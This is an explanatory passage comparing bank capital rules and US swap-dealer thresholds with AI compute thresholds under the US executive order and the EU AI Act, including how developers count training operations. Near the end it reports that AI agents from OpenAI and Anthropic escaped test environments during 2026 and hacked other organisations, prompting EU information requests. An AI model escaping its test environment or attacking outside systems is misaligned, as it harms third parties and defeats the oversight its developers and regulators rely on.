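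A bank that estimates its own risks influences how much capital it has to hold, and small changes in its estimates can change that amount substantially. The Basel Committee publishes examples of the risk weights its formula produces for loans to companies. If a bank estimates that a borrower has a 0.05% chance of defaulting within a year, and that it would lose 40% of the loan in a default, the risk weight is 17.47%. If the chance of default is 0.10%, the risk weight is 26.36%. A $100 million loan therefore needs $1.4 million of capital in the first case and $2.1 million in the second.

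It is very hard to tell which of these estimates is right. Among 1,000 such borrowers, a bank would expect one default every two years if the lower estimate is correct, and one a year if the higher one is. It could easily go several years without learning much, and in the meantime the lower estimate lets it hold less capital.

In a Basel Committee exercise published in 2013, 32 large banks used their own models to estimate the risk of lending to the same governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others, but disagreed about how likely defaults were and how much they would lose. These differences could move a capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points in either direction, though for most banks the effect was less than one point.

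In another exercise, 15 banks calculated the capital they would need for the same imaginary trading portfolios. For the most diversified portfolio, the results ranged from about €13 to €34 million. Some of the spread arose because national supervisors can require a bank to hold extra capital if they don't trust its model.

The Committee estimated that up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights on loans reflected real differences in what banks held, which the weights are meant to capture. But an investor comparing two banks' published ratios couldn't tell how much of the gap came from safer lending and how much from a more optimistic model.

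### The output floor and the leverage ratio

The Committee responded by limiting how far a bank's own models could reduce its requirements. Basel II already had a temporary limit, measured against the 1988 method. In 2017 the Committee agreed on a permanent one, called the output floor. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets using its own models, and again using the standardised weights that other banks use. Its total risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5% of the standardised figure. The Committee's timetable phases this in until 2028.

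Suppose a bank made only loans like the safest one above, with a standardised weight of 100%. Under its own model, it would need $1.4 million of capital per $100 million of loans, and the floor would raise this to $5.8 million. Because the floor applies to the total, a bank with a mixture of assets can still use a very low estimate for one type of loan if its other estimates are cautious.

The leverage ratio compares a bank's Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, with its total exposures, regardless of how risky they are. The ratio must be at least 3%. For each dollar of capital, the bank in the example could lend about $72 under its own model but only $33 under the leverage ratio.

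Even this ratio counts derivatives through a modified version of SA-CCR rather than at their notional amounts, while ordinary assets enter at roughly their accounting value. At notional value, a dealer bank's swaps would far outweigh everything else on its books, even if many of them cancelled out. The main exception is credit protection that the bank has sold. Because the seller can lose the whole sum, the Committee counts this protection at its notional amount, minus some of the protection the bank has bought on the same debt.

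The leverage ratio is simple because it ignores differences in risk between assets, and banks object to it for the same reason. In American Banker's *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change*, the Clearing House, a trade group for large banks, argued that the ratio treats every asset as equally risky, from deposits at the central bank to small business loans and credit card debt. The Federal Reserve accepted part of this argument in 2020, when it let large banking groups leave government bonds and central bank deposits out of their ratios for a year.

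A rule that requires the same capital per dollar of assets, regardless of risk, can make low-risk assets expensive to hold. If a bank needs $3 million of capital for $100 million of government bonds and the same amount for $100 million of risky loans, the loans will probably look more attractive. Risk weights are supposed to remove this temptation, so regulators apply a risk-weighted rule as well, and a bank has to satisfy whichever is stricter.

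### The dog and the frisbee

The best-known case for simple measures is *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), by two Bank of England officials, Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros. Predicting exactly where a frisbee will land takes difficult physics, but dogs can catch one, apparently by running at a speed that keeps it at a roughly constant angle in their field of view. Haldane and Madouros argued that bank regulators had been relying on complex calculations instead of similarly simple rules. They pointed out that the 1988 accord was 30 pages long, while Basel III, the package that followed the financial crisis, was 616.

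Their main test covered about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, just before the crisis. Risk-weighted capital ratios were much the same for the banks that later failed and those that survived, but the failed banks clearly had lower leverage ratios. Measures that used the market value of a bank's shares also distinguished the two groups better than the risk-weighted ratios did.

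Overfitting is one explanation. A model with thousands of parameters can match past losses closely, but some of what it matches will be coincidence, so it will predict future losses badly. The problem gets worse when there are fewer losses to learn from. According to the Bank of England's summary of the paper (2012), Haldane and Madouros also thought that complex rules were expensive to apply and encouraged people to focus on satisfying the rules. They wanted regulators to rely less on banks' internal models and to give the leverage ratio equal standing with risk-weighted ratios.

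The result did not hold when Haldane and Madouros looked at failures among a much broader set of American banks. In that sample, the risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor of failure and the leverage ratio was not. A likely reason is that most American banks are small and make ordinary loans that fit well into broad risk categories. The largest banks hold complicated assets and often use their own models, so their risk weights are easier to get wrong.

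Testing a measure before banks have a reason to manipulate it can also be misleading. Most large European banks had no leverage requirement in 2006, so they had little reason to make their leverage look lower than it was. American banks had a requirement, but it counted only assets on their balance sheets, and before the crisis many of them had moved assets into separate vehicles that didn't appear there. The Basel version includes many off-balance-sheet commitments, but banks can still look for others that it misses.

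Later research has mostly favoured the leverage ratio, though not by much. Mayes and Stremmel (2014) studied American bank failures from 1992 to 2012 and found that the leverage ratio predicted them slightly better than the risk-weighted ratio did. *Bank Leverage Ratios, Risk and Competition*, which covers banks in Europe and the United States, found that the leverage ratio was more often statistically significant than the risk-adjusted measure. But the relationship between capital and risk varied between the two regions, before and after the crisis, and between banks with low and high leverage ratios. Competition between banks, which neither ratio measures, also helped to predict risk in almost every test.

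Haldane and Madouros could check two competing ratios against a list of banks that had failed. The AI rules have had no comparable test, because nobody has a list of AI disasters long enough to show whether training compute would have identified the models responsible. With so little data to fit it to, there is good reason to distrust an elaborate formula for AI risk, but that is not evidence that counting operations is any better.

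Grill, Lang and Smith, in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, examined the worry that a simple ratio pushes banks towards risky assets. In their theoretical model, banks constrained by the rule take slightly more risk, but the extra capital more than offsets this. Their data on EU banks supported this result and suggested that a leverage requirement would make highly leveraged banks significantly less likely to fail.

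The risk-weighted rules help contain the extra risk by requiring Tier 1 capital of at least 6% of risk-weighted assets. A bank with Tier 1 capital of exactly 3% of its exposures can therefore swap safe assets for riskier ones only until its average risk weight reaches 50%. Beyond that point, it has to raise more capital.

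## The $8 billion line for US swap dealers

Risk weights and the leverage ratio apply to firms that regulators have already identified as banks. After 2008, American regulators also had to decide which firms in the swap market to supervise. They set a threshold based on notional value, which makes this rule the closest parallel in finance to a compute threshold.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform after the crisis, requires swap dealers to register, manage their risks, exchange collateral, keep daily trading records and follow rules on how they treat customers. The Act put the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) in charge of most swaps and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in charge of the rest, such as credit default swaps on a single company. The CFTC and SEC (2012) wrote the detailed definitions together. Congress had told them to exempt firms that did only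 a trivial amount of dealing, and the CFTC's rule exempts a firm whose dealing over the past 12 months totals no more than $8 billion in notional value.

### What a firm has to count

A firm adds up the notional amounts of the swaps that it and any unregistered company under the same control signed as dealers during the year. A bank therefore can't stay under the line by splitting its business among subsidiaries. The firm can leave out several kinds of swap, including swaps with its own affiliates and swaps that hedge its stocks of a physical commodity. If a contract magnifies the payments, the firm has to use the effective notional amount, so a $10 million swap that pays ten times the change in interest rates counts as $100 million.

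The total counts swaps signed over a year, while the market totals given earlier count contracts still open. A dealer that signs a $2 billion three-month swap every quarter reaches $8 billion in a year, and so does a dealer that signs $8 billion of 30-year swaps. Under the duration formula in the bank capital rules, the second dealer would have about 250 times as much interest rate risk at the end of the year.

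Notional value isn't always easy to calculate either. An interest rate swap is written for a sum of money, but a swap on oil or gas is written for a quantity, which the firm has to multiply by a price. A company that deals in swaps on 100 million barrels of oil a year would be under the $8 billion line at $60 a barrel and over it at $90, with no change in its business.

### Why the line didn't fall to $3 billion

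In 2012 the two regulators had little data on swap trading. Several commenters had suggested exempting any firm with less than 0.001% of the market, and the regulators settled on a limit of $3 billion, which would be 0.001% of a market of about $300 trillion. They allowed $8 billion for a transition period while the CFTC began collecting reports on individual swaps. The CFTC postponed the drop to $3 billion twice and cancelled it in 2018.

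By then the CFTC could estimate how much of the market different thresholds would cover. The table uses 2017 figures from the CFTC's *De Minimis Exception to the Swap Dealer Definition* (2018), which exclude commodity swaps. A swap is covered if at least one side would probably have to register as a swap dealer, and a counterparty is covered if it traded with at least one such dealer.

| Line | Notional covered | Trades covered | Counterparties covered |
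|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 99.96% | 99.83% | 90.75% |
| $8 billion | 99.95% | 99.77% | 88.80% |
| $100 billion | 99.88% | 99.20% | 81.19% |

Lowering the line to $3 billion would have covered another $19 billion of swaps in a market of $221 trillion and given 680 more counterparties a registered dealer. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, argued that protecting hundreds of firms was a benefit even if the percentage was small. The CFTC replied that percentages mattered more here, and that small dealers might stop offering swaps to avoid the cost of registering. SVB, a bank, put that cost at $8 to $10 million initially and $2 million a year afterwards.

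The same figures could have justified a much higher line, since raising it to $100 billion would barely have reduced the notional value covered. But 2,645 counterparties would have lost their only registered dealer, which the CFTC gave as a reason not to raise the line. Notional value is so concentrated in the largest firms that almost any line looks adequate by that measure alone.

The evidence was weaker for commodities. The CFTC couldn't calculate notional amounts for these swaps, so it counted trades and counterparties instead, and found that only 86% of trades involved a registered dealer. It also found 42 unregistered firms with ten or more counterparties. Six senators asked why the CFTC was cancelling the lower line for energy swaps when it lacked the relevant data. The CFTC answered that a lower line might drive away small dealers that farmers and energy companies relied on, and that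 many of the 42 firms seemed to deal in swaps only as a sideline.

### Major swap participants

A firm can threaten the financial system without being a dealer, for example by building up a huge position for its own account. The Dodd-Frank Act has a second category for such firms, the major swap participant, which depends on exposure. Regulators look at uncollateralized outward exposure, which is roughly what a firm owes on its swaps at current prices, minus the collateral it has handed over. AIG's supervisor needed this figure, because it is the amount other firms would lose if the firm failed.

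Under the SEC's tests (SEC 2026), a firm stays out of the category if its average daily exposure is below $1 billion in each major type of swap and below $2 billion in total. Its exposure must also be below $2 billion in each type and $4 billion in total once an allowance for potential future exposure is added. Some firms can leave out positions that hedge their business risks when they apply the limits for each type of swap. The CFTC's tests take the same form, with higher limits for interest rate swaps.

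AIG's swaps had lost $11.5 billion by the end of 2007, so AIG would have been over the $1 billion limit unless it had handed over at least $10.5 billion in collateral.

Very few firms have registered in this category. In late 2013 the register listed two, MBIA Insurance, which guarantees bonds, and Cournot Financial Products. The CFTC's list of swap dealers had 87 entries around then, according to The OTC Space's *How Many Swap Dealers?* (2013), although one bank seemed to be on it twice. A firm can stay below the exposure limits by posting collateral, which is largely what the regulators wanted, so a short list may mean the rules are working. It could also mean the limits are too high to cover any firm in normal times.

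### The alternatives to notional value

In a 2015 report, CFTC staff discussed other ways of choosing dealers, including separate lines for each type of swap, a test with several factors, and tiers of regulation. In 2018 the agency asked whether it should also exempt firms with few enough counterparties or trades, even if their notional amount was over the line. Most commenters opposed this. Counting counterparties would have favored a seller like AIG, which wrote very large contracts. The CFTC also found that 17% of registered dealers had fewer than ten counterparties.

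Banks wanted a measure of risk. The American Bankers Association (ABA) suggested initial margin, because riskier contracts need more of this collateral. The ABA Banking Journal reported that the association also paid for a study by NERA, an economics consultancy, which proposed measures of uncollateralized exposure. NERA estimated that the $3 billion line would have cost registrants $129.6 million over ten years and covered 0.1% more of the market.

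Some of the best arguments for notional value came from groups that wanted tougher rules. Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of campaign groups, said that notional was stable because it didn't depend on market valuations, model forecasts, or bankruptcy law, as credit exposure does. The group also said that notional was a good guide to operational risk, such as errors in processing trades, which remains even when two contracts cancel out. Better Markets pointed out that the Act exempts a small "quantity" of dealing and doesn't mention low risk.

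The CFTC's reasons were mostly practical. It wanted a simple, objective test, and firms had already built systems to track their notional amounts. It said it might still move to a risk-based measure.

Even this simple test costs money, because a firm near the line has to decide which of its swaps count as dealing. The CFTC estimated that the first such analysis would cost about $79,000 per firm. The average in NERA's survey of banks was $657,696, but only eight banks replied and the median was $188,095.

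Brian Quintenz, a commissioner, voted for the $8 billion line but called notional value "a meaningless measure of risk" and complained that it put small firms with low-risk business under the same rules as the largest banks. J. Christopher Giancarlo, the CFTC's chairman, ordered a study of other measures. The CFTC (2019) published the results the following July, focusing on swaps that firms trade on exchanges or put through clearing houses. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a swap and pays if one of them fails, which is an argument for not counting these swaps. The National Law Review's *CFTC Report Concerning On-Venue and Cleared Swaps* (2019) found that the study had plenty of data but few conclusions. The CFTC does not appear to have changed the measure since.

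### Entity-netted notionals

Giancarlo had already asked the CFTC's chief economist, Bruce Tuckman, for a better measure of the swap market's size. On 1 February 2018, Giancarlo (2018), in *Remarks of Chairman J. Christopher Giancarlo before Derivcon 2018*, said that swaps had "a problem of large numbers", because totals in the hundreds of trillions confused journalists and Congress. Tuckman and colleagues at the CFTC proposed entity-netted notionals, or ENNs, which they calculate in three steps:

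1. Convert each contract into the amount of five-year swaps with the same sensitivity to interest rates.
2. For each pair of firms, offset the contracts that gain when rates rise against those that gain when rates fall, one currency at a time.
3. Add up what is left across all pairs.

Suppose a bank pays the fixed rate on a $100 million ten-year swap with an insurer and receives the fixed rate on a $100 million five-year swap with the same insurer. By the duration formula in the bank capital rules, the ten-year swap is about 1.78 times as sensitive to rates as the five-year swap, so it counts as $178 million of five-year swaps. The five-year swap offsets $100 million of that, which leaves a net position of $78 million on a notional amount of $200 million. If the bank had signed the five-year swap with somebody else, the two positions would add up to $278 million, more than the notional amount.

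The Jim Hamilton Blog (2018) reports that interest rate swaps had a total notional value of $179 trillion in December 2017. Converting to five-year equivalents reduced this to $109 trillion, because most of the contracts had short maturities. Netting within pairs of firms then reduced it to $15 trillion, a little over 8% of the original figure, because the two firms often hold contracts that offset one another, as Finadium explains.

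The $15 trillion measures how much interest rate risk firms have passed to each other. It doesn't measure credit exposure, which was much smaller, because it ignores collateral and what firms owe each other at current prices. A new swap counts in full even though its replacement cost is zero. The measure also offsets contracts only within pairs of firms, so chains of dealers remain. In the Lehman example, where A, B and C had each sold protection to the next dealer, this offsetting would have removed nothing.

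The CFTC later calculated ENNs for credit default swaps and currencies as well, and *Risk Transfer with Interest Rate Swaps* (Baker, Haynes and colleagues, 2021) presented the measure in an academic journal. The updates listed on the CFTC website end with the third quarter of 2022. Giancarlo had asked his staff to consider using ENNs as a registration test for swaps outside clearing houses, but so far ENNs have mainly served as a statistic.

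### Another $8 billion line, for collateral

Notional value also determines which firms have to exchange initial margin on swaps that don't go through a clearing house. The American rules apply to financial firms that, together with their affiliates, have an average daily notional amount over $8 billion. The rules call this "material swaps exposure", even though it is a notional amount. Unlike the dealer test, it measures contracts that are still open.

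Regulators phased in the requirement from 2016, starting with the largest firms, and the last phase was due in September 2020. According to Patel, in *CFTC Staff Members Analyze Latest Phase of Initial Margin Regime Implementation*, economists at the CFTC found that it would apply to a substantial number of firms with fairly low notional amounts. Many of these firms mostly held currency swaps in which the two sides exchange the currencies themselves. These swaps count towards the $8 billion but don't require initial margin, so a firm could cross the line mainly because of contracts the requirement doesn't cover. The firms objected that setting up margin arrangements would cost too much for the little risk involved.

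The regulators kept the line and gave the firms more time. The CFTC's *Margin Requirements for Uncleared Swaps for Swap Dealers and Major Swap Participants* (2019) proposed a delay to September 2021 for the smaller firms, and those closest to the line eventually had until September 2022. The rules already contained a second test, based on risk. Two firms over the $8 billion line have to exchange initial margin only if the amount they calculate for their swaps with each other is more than $50 million, and then they exchange only the excess. A firm with a large notional amount and little risk may therefore have to calculate initial margin but never post any collateral.

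### What regulators gained and lost

The main advantage of selecting firms by notional value is that it is known as soon as a firm signs a contract. AIG's swaps grew by $106.5 billion in the year before its supervisor's 2007 review, so AIG must have signed many times $8 billion of new contracts. A notional threshold would have identified AIG while the swaps were still worth roughly what it had expected. A test of current exposure would have missed AIG until mortgage prices fell, when it would have been hard for AIG to reduce its position. Including potential future exposure helps, but that figure is an estimate, and in early 2007 it would probably have been low.

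Once a firm registers, regulators can use more complicated measures, such as SA-CCR, the formula for turning derivatives into loan equivalents. They can require models, legal opinions and daily valuations from a hundred or so dealers, but they couldn't reasonably demand them from all 39,107 firms in the CFTC's 2017 data.

The $8 billion line may also lead a dealer with $7 billion of business to turn customers away to avoid registering, and those customers may end up with a large bank instead. Quintenz had heard from small dealers that they would need far more than $8 billion of business to cover the cost of registering. Conversely, a firm could take large risks through a few contracts and stay under the line. The exposure test for major participants is meant to catch such a firm, but only if its exposure reaches about a billion dollars.

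A compute threshold usually applies to one model at a time, while the $8 billion line applies to the combined dealing of a firm and its affiliates. The CFTC could also check its line, because firms report their swaps whether or not they are registered dealers. It found that the 6,440 firms that never traded with a registered dealer had only $68 billion of swaps in total, an average of about $11 million each. An AI regulator that gets reports only from developers above its threshold can't make the same check.

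A line that regulators set before they have good data can fit the market badly, as happened at the SEC. In 2011 the SEC estimated that credit default swaps made up about 95% of trading in the contracts it regulates, by notional amount. In 2024 the other contracts, which include swaps on shares, accounted for more than 99% of recorded trading. The SEC's staff warn that the two datasets differ in scope and that the newer reports have quality problems. The SEC has postponed the planned cuts to its own dealer lines until May 2028 and is asking the public whether to change the lines.

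## The European Union's line at 10^25 operations

The United States set the first national compute thresholds with even less data than the SEC had for swaps. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the federal government about any model they trained, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected it from theft and how it performed in safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, when very few models had been trained with that much compute.

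The order also had a lower line of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genes and proteins. Such a model might help someone design a dangerous virus, but it is usually far smaller than a chatbot, so the main line would have missed it. The lower line worked like a crude risk weight, because it made an operation on biological data count 1,000 times as much as any other. The factor of 1,000 was a judgement, because officials had no record of past harm from biological models to base it on. The Basel Committee could base its factors for derivatives on past price swings.

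The weight also applied either in full or not at all, depending on whether the training data was mainly biological. Suppose one developer used 10^25 operations to train a model on data that was 45% biological, and another used 2 × 10^23 on data that was 55% biological. If "mainly" means more than half, only the second would have had to report, although the first used about 40 times as many operations on biological data.

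### The presumption in Article 51

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can test for these before a model exists, so the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The Act has no separate threshold for biology.

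The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, interprets these rules. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They also set a lower line, 10^23 operations, for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission chose it because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters. A speech transcription model can be over this line and still not count as general-purpose, because it does only one thing.

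| Rule | Line | Models it applies to | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 to 2025 | 10^26 | Any | Reports to the government |
| US executive order, 2023 to 2025 | 10^23 | Trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government |
| EU guidelines | 10^23 | Able to produce language, or to make images or video from text | Documentation and copyright duties |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | General-purpose | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test, protect and report |

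A developer has to estimate a model's total training operations before the main training run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is over 10^25. In the same notification, the developer can argue that the model is an exception, but it has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. The duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end that day, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

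The 10^25 line will probably match the definition less well over time. The Commission says that "the most advanced models" is a moving standard, but the line stays at 10^25 until somebody changes it. As developers train larger models, one that took 2 × 10^25 operations will fall further behind the most advanced, and its developer will have a better case for an exception. The Commission will consider how far a model exceeds the line when it weighs such a case.

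A developer can't escape the classification by pointing to safeguards, such as its model refusing dangerous requests, because the Commission considers that the risk is still there and someone has to keep managing it. Safeguards count later, as part of the developer's duty to reduce risk. The Basel Committee was similarly strict about close-out clauses in 1988.

The Commission can also designate a model below the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data and compute, kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, tools and number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Tools and users are part of deployable capability, so these criteria track it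 much more closely than the operation count does. The American category of major swap participant has a similar purpose.

### What a developer has to count

The Commission generally wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. If it builds a model by merging others, it has to count the compute that went into each one.

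A provider can leave out of its count the compute it spends on testing the model and on failed experiments whose only benefit was what its staff learned. It can also leave out the compute spent on generating synthetic data that anybody can download, and on auxiliary models such as those that grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

The most important exclusion is for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The developer doesn't have to count the operations used to train the larger model. Suppose it spends 3 × 10^26 operations on a large model, keeps that model in-house, and uses another 2 × 10^24 to have it write training text for a small one. Training the small model takes 6 × 10^24. The small model's official total is 8 × 10^24, which is under the 10^25 line, although producing it took more than 3 × 10^26.

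American banks did something similar before 2008, when they moved assets into vehicles that their leverage ratios didn't cover. The Commission could designate the small model, or argue that the large one is already on the market, because it counts a model as on the market when its internal use is essential to a product for other people. But counting the large model's training in full against every small model distilled from it would put some fairly weak models over the line.

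### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers can estimate their compute from the hardware or from the model's design. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

Training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that they achieve in practice. Suppose a developer runs 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days, which is 5.18 million seconds. The Commission puts the H100's peak speed at 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the total is

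5,000 × 5.18 million × 989 trillion × 0.40 = 1.03 × 10^25

This model is just over the line. If the chips had averaged 35% instead, the total would have been 9.0 × 10^24, and the developer would not have had to file a notification.

The second method works from the model's architecture. For many language models the formula is

Training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads during training. Predicting each one takes the usual two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If the model in the example has 100 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, the total is 9.0 × 10^24 operations. That is under the line, but the other method puts the same training run over it, and the Commission lets the developer choose which to use.

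The developer still has to add the rest of its compute. If the training data included 1 trillion synthetic tokens, chosen from 6 trillion generated by a model of the same size, generating all 6 trillion took 1.2 × 10^24 operations. This raises the total by the second method to 1.02 × 10^25, which would be below 10^25 without the discarded tokens.

The formula only suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models now use mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For a model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion of them per token and is trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, counting only the parameters used per token gives 3.6 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 600 billion would wrongly give 5.4 × 10^25, fifteen times as much.

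The Commission accepts any method if the developer honestly believes the result is within 30% of the truth. It also asks for two significant figures, which is a little odd, because a reported total of 2.3 × 10^25 could stand for anything between about 1.6 and 3.0 × 10^25. The margin matters more near the line, where a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25.

Errors can also be much larger than 30%. To justify its lower line, the Commission worked out totals for eight unnamed small models. One, a language model with a billion parameters, took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, which the Commission converted to 6.5 × 10^23 operations by assuming 50% utilisation. For the architecture formula to give the same answer, the model would have had to train on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as the Commission gives for any other language model on the list.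 The chips probably ran well below 50% utilisation, or the hours included other work.

Comparing the two methods would expose such errors. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, recommends making developers report both. Lennart Heim co-wrote the study and the 2024 paper on compute thresholds discussed earlier.

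### High and low precision

Computers store numbers with a limited number of binary digits, or bits. Chips can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, but with more rounding. Under the guidelines, every operation counts the same whatever its precision.

The H100 can do up to 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about 1,980 trillion with 8-bit numbers. If the developer in the example trained entirely with 8-bit numbers and still achieved 40% of the peak, the same 5,000 chips would do 2.05 × 10^25 operations in the same 60 days, twice the 16-bit count. Jack Clark's estimate of the chip time needed to reach the legal thresholds used a top speed of about 2,000 trillion, so it implies about 3.5 million chip-hours for 10^25 operations. The Commission's 16-bit figure implies about 7 million.

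Ignoring precision is defensible. The architecture formula depends only on parameters and tokens, the quantities that scaling laws connect to pretraining loss, and a developer that moves to 8-bit numbers can use more of both. If rounding made the model learn less from each token, the count would overstate what the developer gained. American export rules for chips do account for precision, by multiplying speed by the number of bits.

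This causes trouble for the hardware method, because the Commission asks for a chip's peak speed without specifying the number format. Its own examples use the 16-bit figure. A developer that trained with 8-bit numbers but copied the Commission's figure could report half of the operations it performed.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has no compute figure for about half of the models it considers notable, and many of its figures for the rest are its own estimates. The Commission has nothing like the CFTC's swap reports, but Erben and colleagues suggest some partial substitutes. Cloud companies could identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute, as banks identify their customers under money-laundering rules, and regulators could keep a list of large computing clusters. The Commission could also investigate any model that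 performs unusually well for its reported compute. They concede that thorough checking is probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements.

### Companies that modify a model

The Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model. If a developer keeps training a model that started at 9 × 10^24 operations, the new operations add to the total, and the developer has to notify the Commission when it expects the total to pass 10^25.

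A different company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 10^26 operations, another company could use 3 × 10^25 to modify it without taking on those duties, even though that is three times the amount at which a new model is presumed risky.

The Commission chose a relative test because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more operations than training a small one, so a fixed number would have made large models harder to modify. But compute is a particularly poor guide to the effect of modifications, since fine-tuning can change a model a great deal with very few operations. A company could remove a model's safeguards, or train it to break into computers, and stay far below the one-third threshold.

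The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test, which it describes as forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents this as an advantage, because most companies can build on existing models without much extra work. The original developer is still responsible for its own model and is supposed to consider how others might change it. Above one third, the Commission puts duties on the modifier because the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of such large changes.

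If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the legal line, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. In the example above, a modifier who knew the original's total would have a limit ten times as high as one who didn't. The developers of the largest models often keep their totals secret, so the lower limit may usually apply.

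### How many models will cross the line

In April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 operations, and two had used more than 10^26, according to estimates cited by Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They forecast how many there would be by the end of 2028:

| Line | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
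| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning began with the total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is the average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower one given three times the weight. They assumed that 40% of the total would go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as developers had from 2017 to 2023, and simulated individual models until the compute ran out.

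The range is so wide partly because several of these inputs are judgement calls. The forecast may be too low because the data cover only notable models and miss smaller ones. It may also overstate the Commission's workload, since the Act doesn't apply to models that developers release only outside the EU, and some image and video models may not count as general-purpose.

Training compute was as concentrated as swaps were. In 2023 about 90% of it went into models within a factor of ten of the largest, so a line near the top covers most of the compute regardless of its exact position. The number of models covered depends much more on where the line falls, and it determines how much work the regulator has. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the unit doesn't grow, each staff member would have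 four or five models to follow under the median forecast.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the line to 10^26. They thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including some from earlier generations that probably don't pose systemic risks, and that a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that raising the line would help only for a while. Its median estimate is that 81 models would be above 10^26 by the end of 2028, at least four times as many as Erben and colleagues had in mind. Erben and colleagues also proposed reviewing the line twice a year, and suggested that it could follow the size of the largest training runs.

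A regulator that wanted to keep watching every model above a certain level of ability would have to lower the line as algorithms improve. Erben and colleagues note that whether to raise or lower the line depends on the regulator's goal. A regulator that wants early warning of new abilities can concentrate on the largest models and let the line rise. But if it is worried about a particular danger, such as help with making weapons, a rising line would exclude more and more models that pose that danger.

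The study also found that the link between compute and capability had weakened. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after pretraining, mostly to improve its reasoning. Models can also do better by using more compute when they answer, which no training count includes. The study acknowledges that its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

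### The Commission's use of its powers

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the line when technology makes this necessary, which it can do without a new law. In July 2025 MLex, a news service that covers regulation, reported that the Commission would present member states with a plan in September for updating the line. France and Germany wanted a higher line to reduce the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned about the technology's dangers, was among the experts who supported a revision.

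An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk, which could have made the classification depend less on compute. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, and that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months. The EU amended the AI Act in July through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but mainly to delay the rules for high-risk systems and to ban certain abusive uses. As of December 2026, the threshold still appears to be 10^25 operations.

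The Commission has been able to designate models and rule on exceptions since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 it also gained the power to enforce developers' duties. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

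Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the first use of these powers. In October the Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations during the summer. It was still assessing the replies in early December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), although Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

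The compute line matters to these cases mainly because the duties to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents apply only to models in the systemic-risk group. The law is less clear about when those duties begin. A developer may have to notify the Commission before training starts, but the Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far.

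## Claude models trained below 10^26 operations

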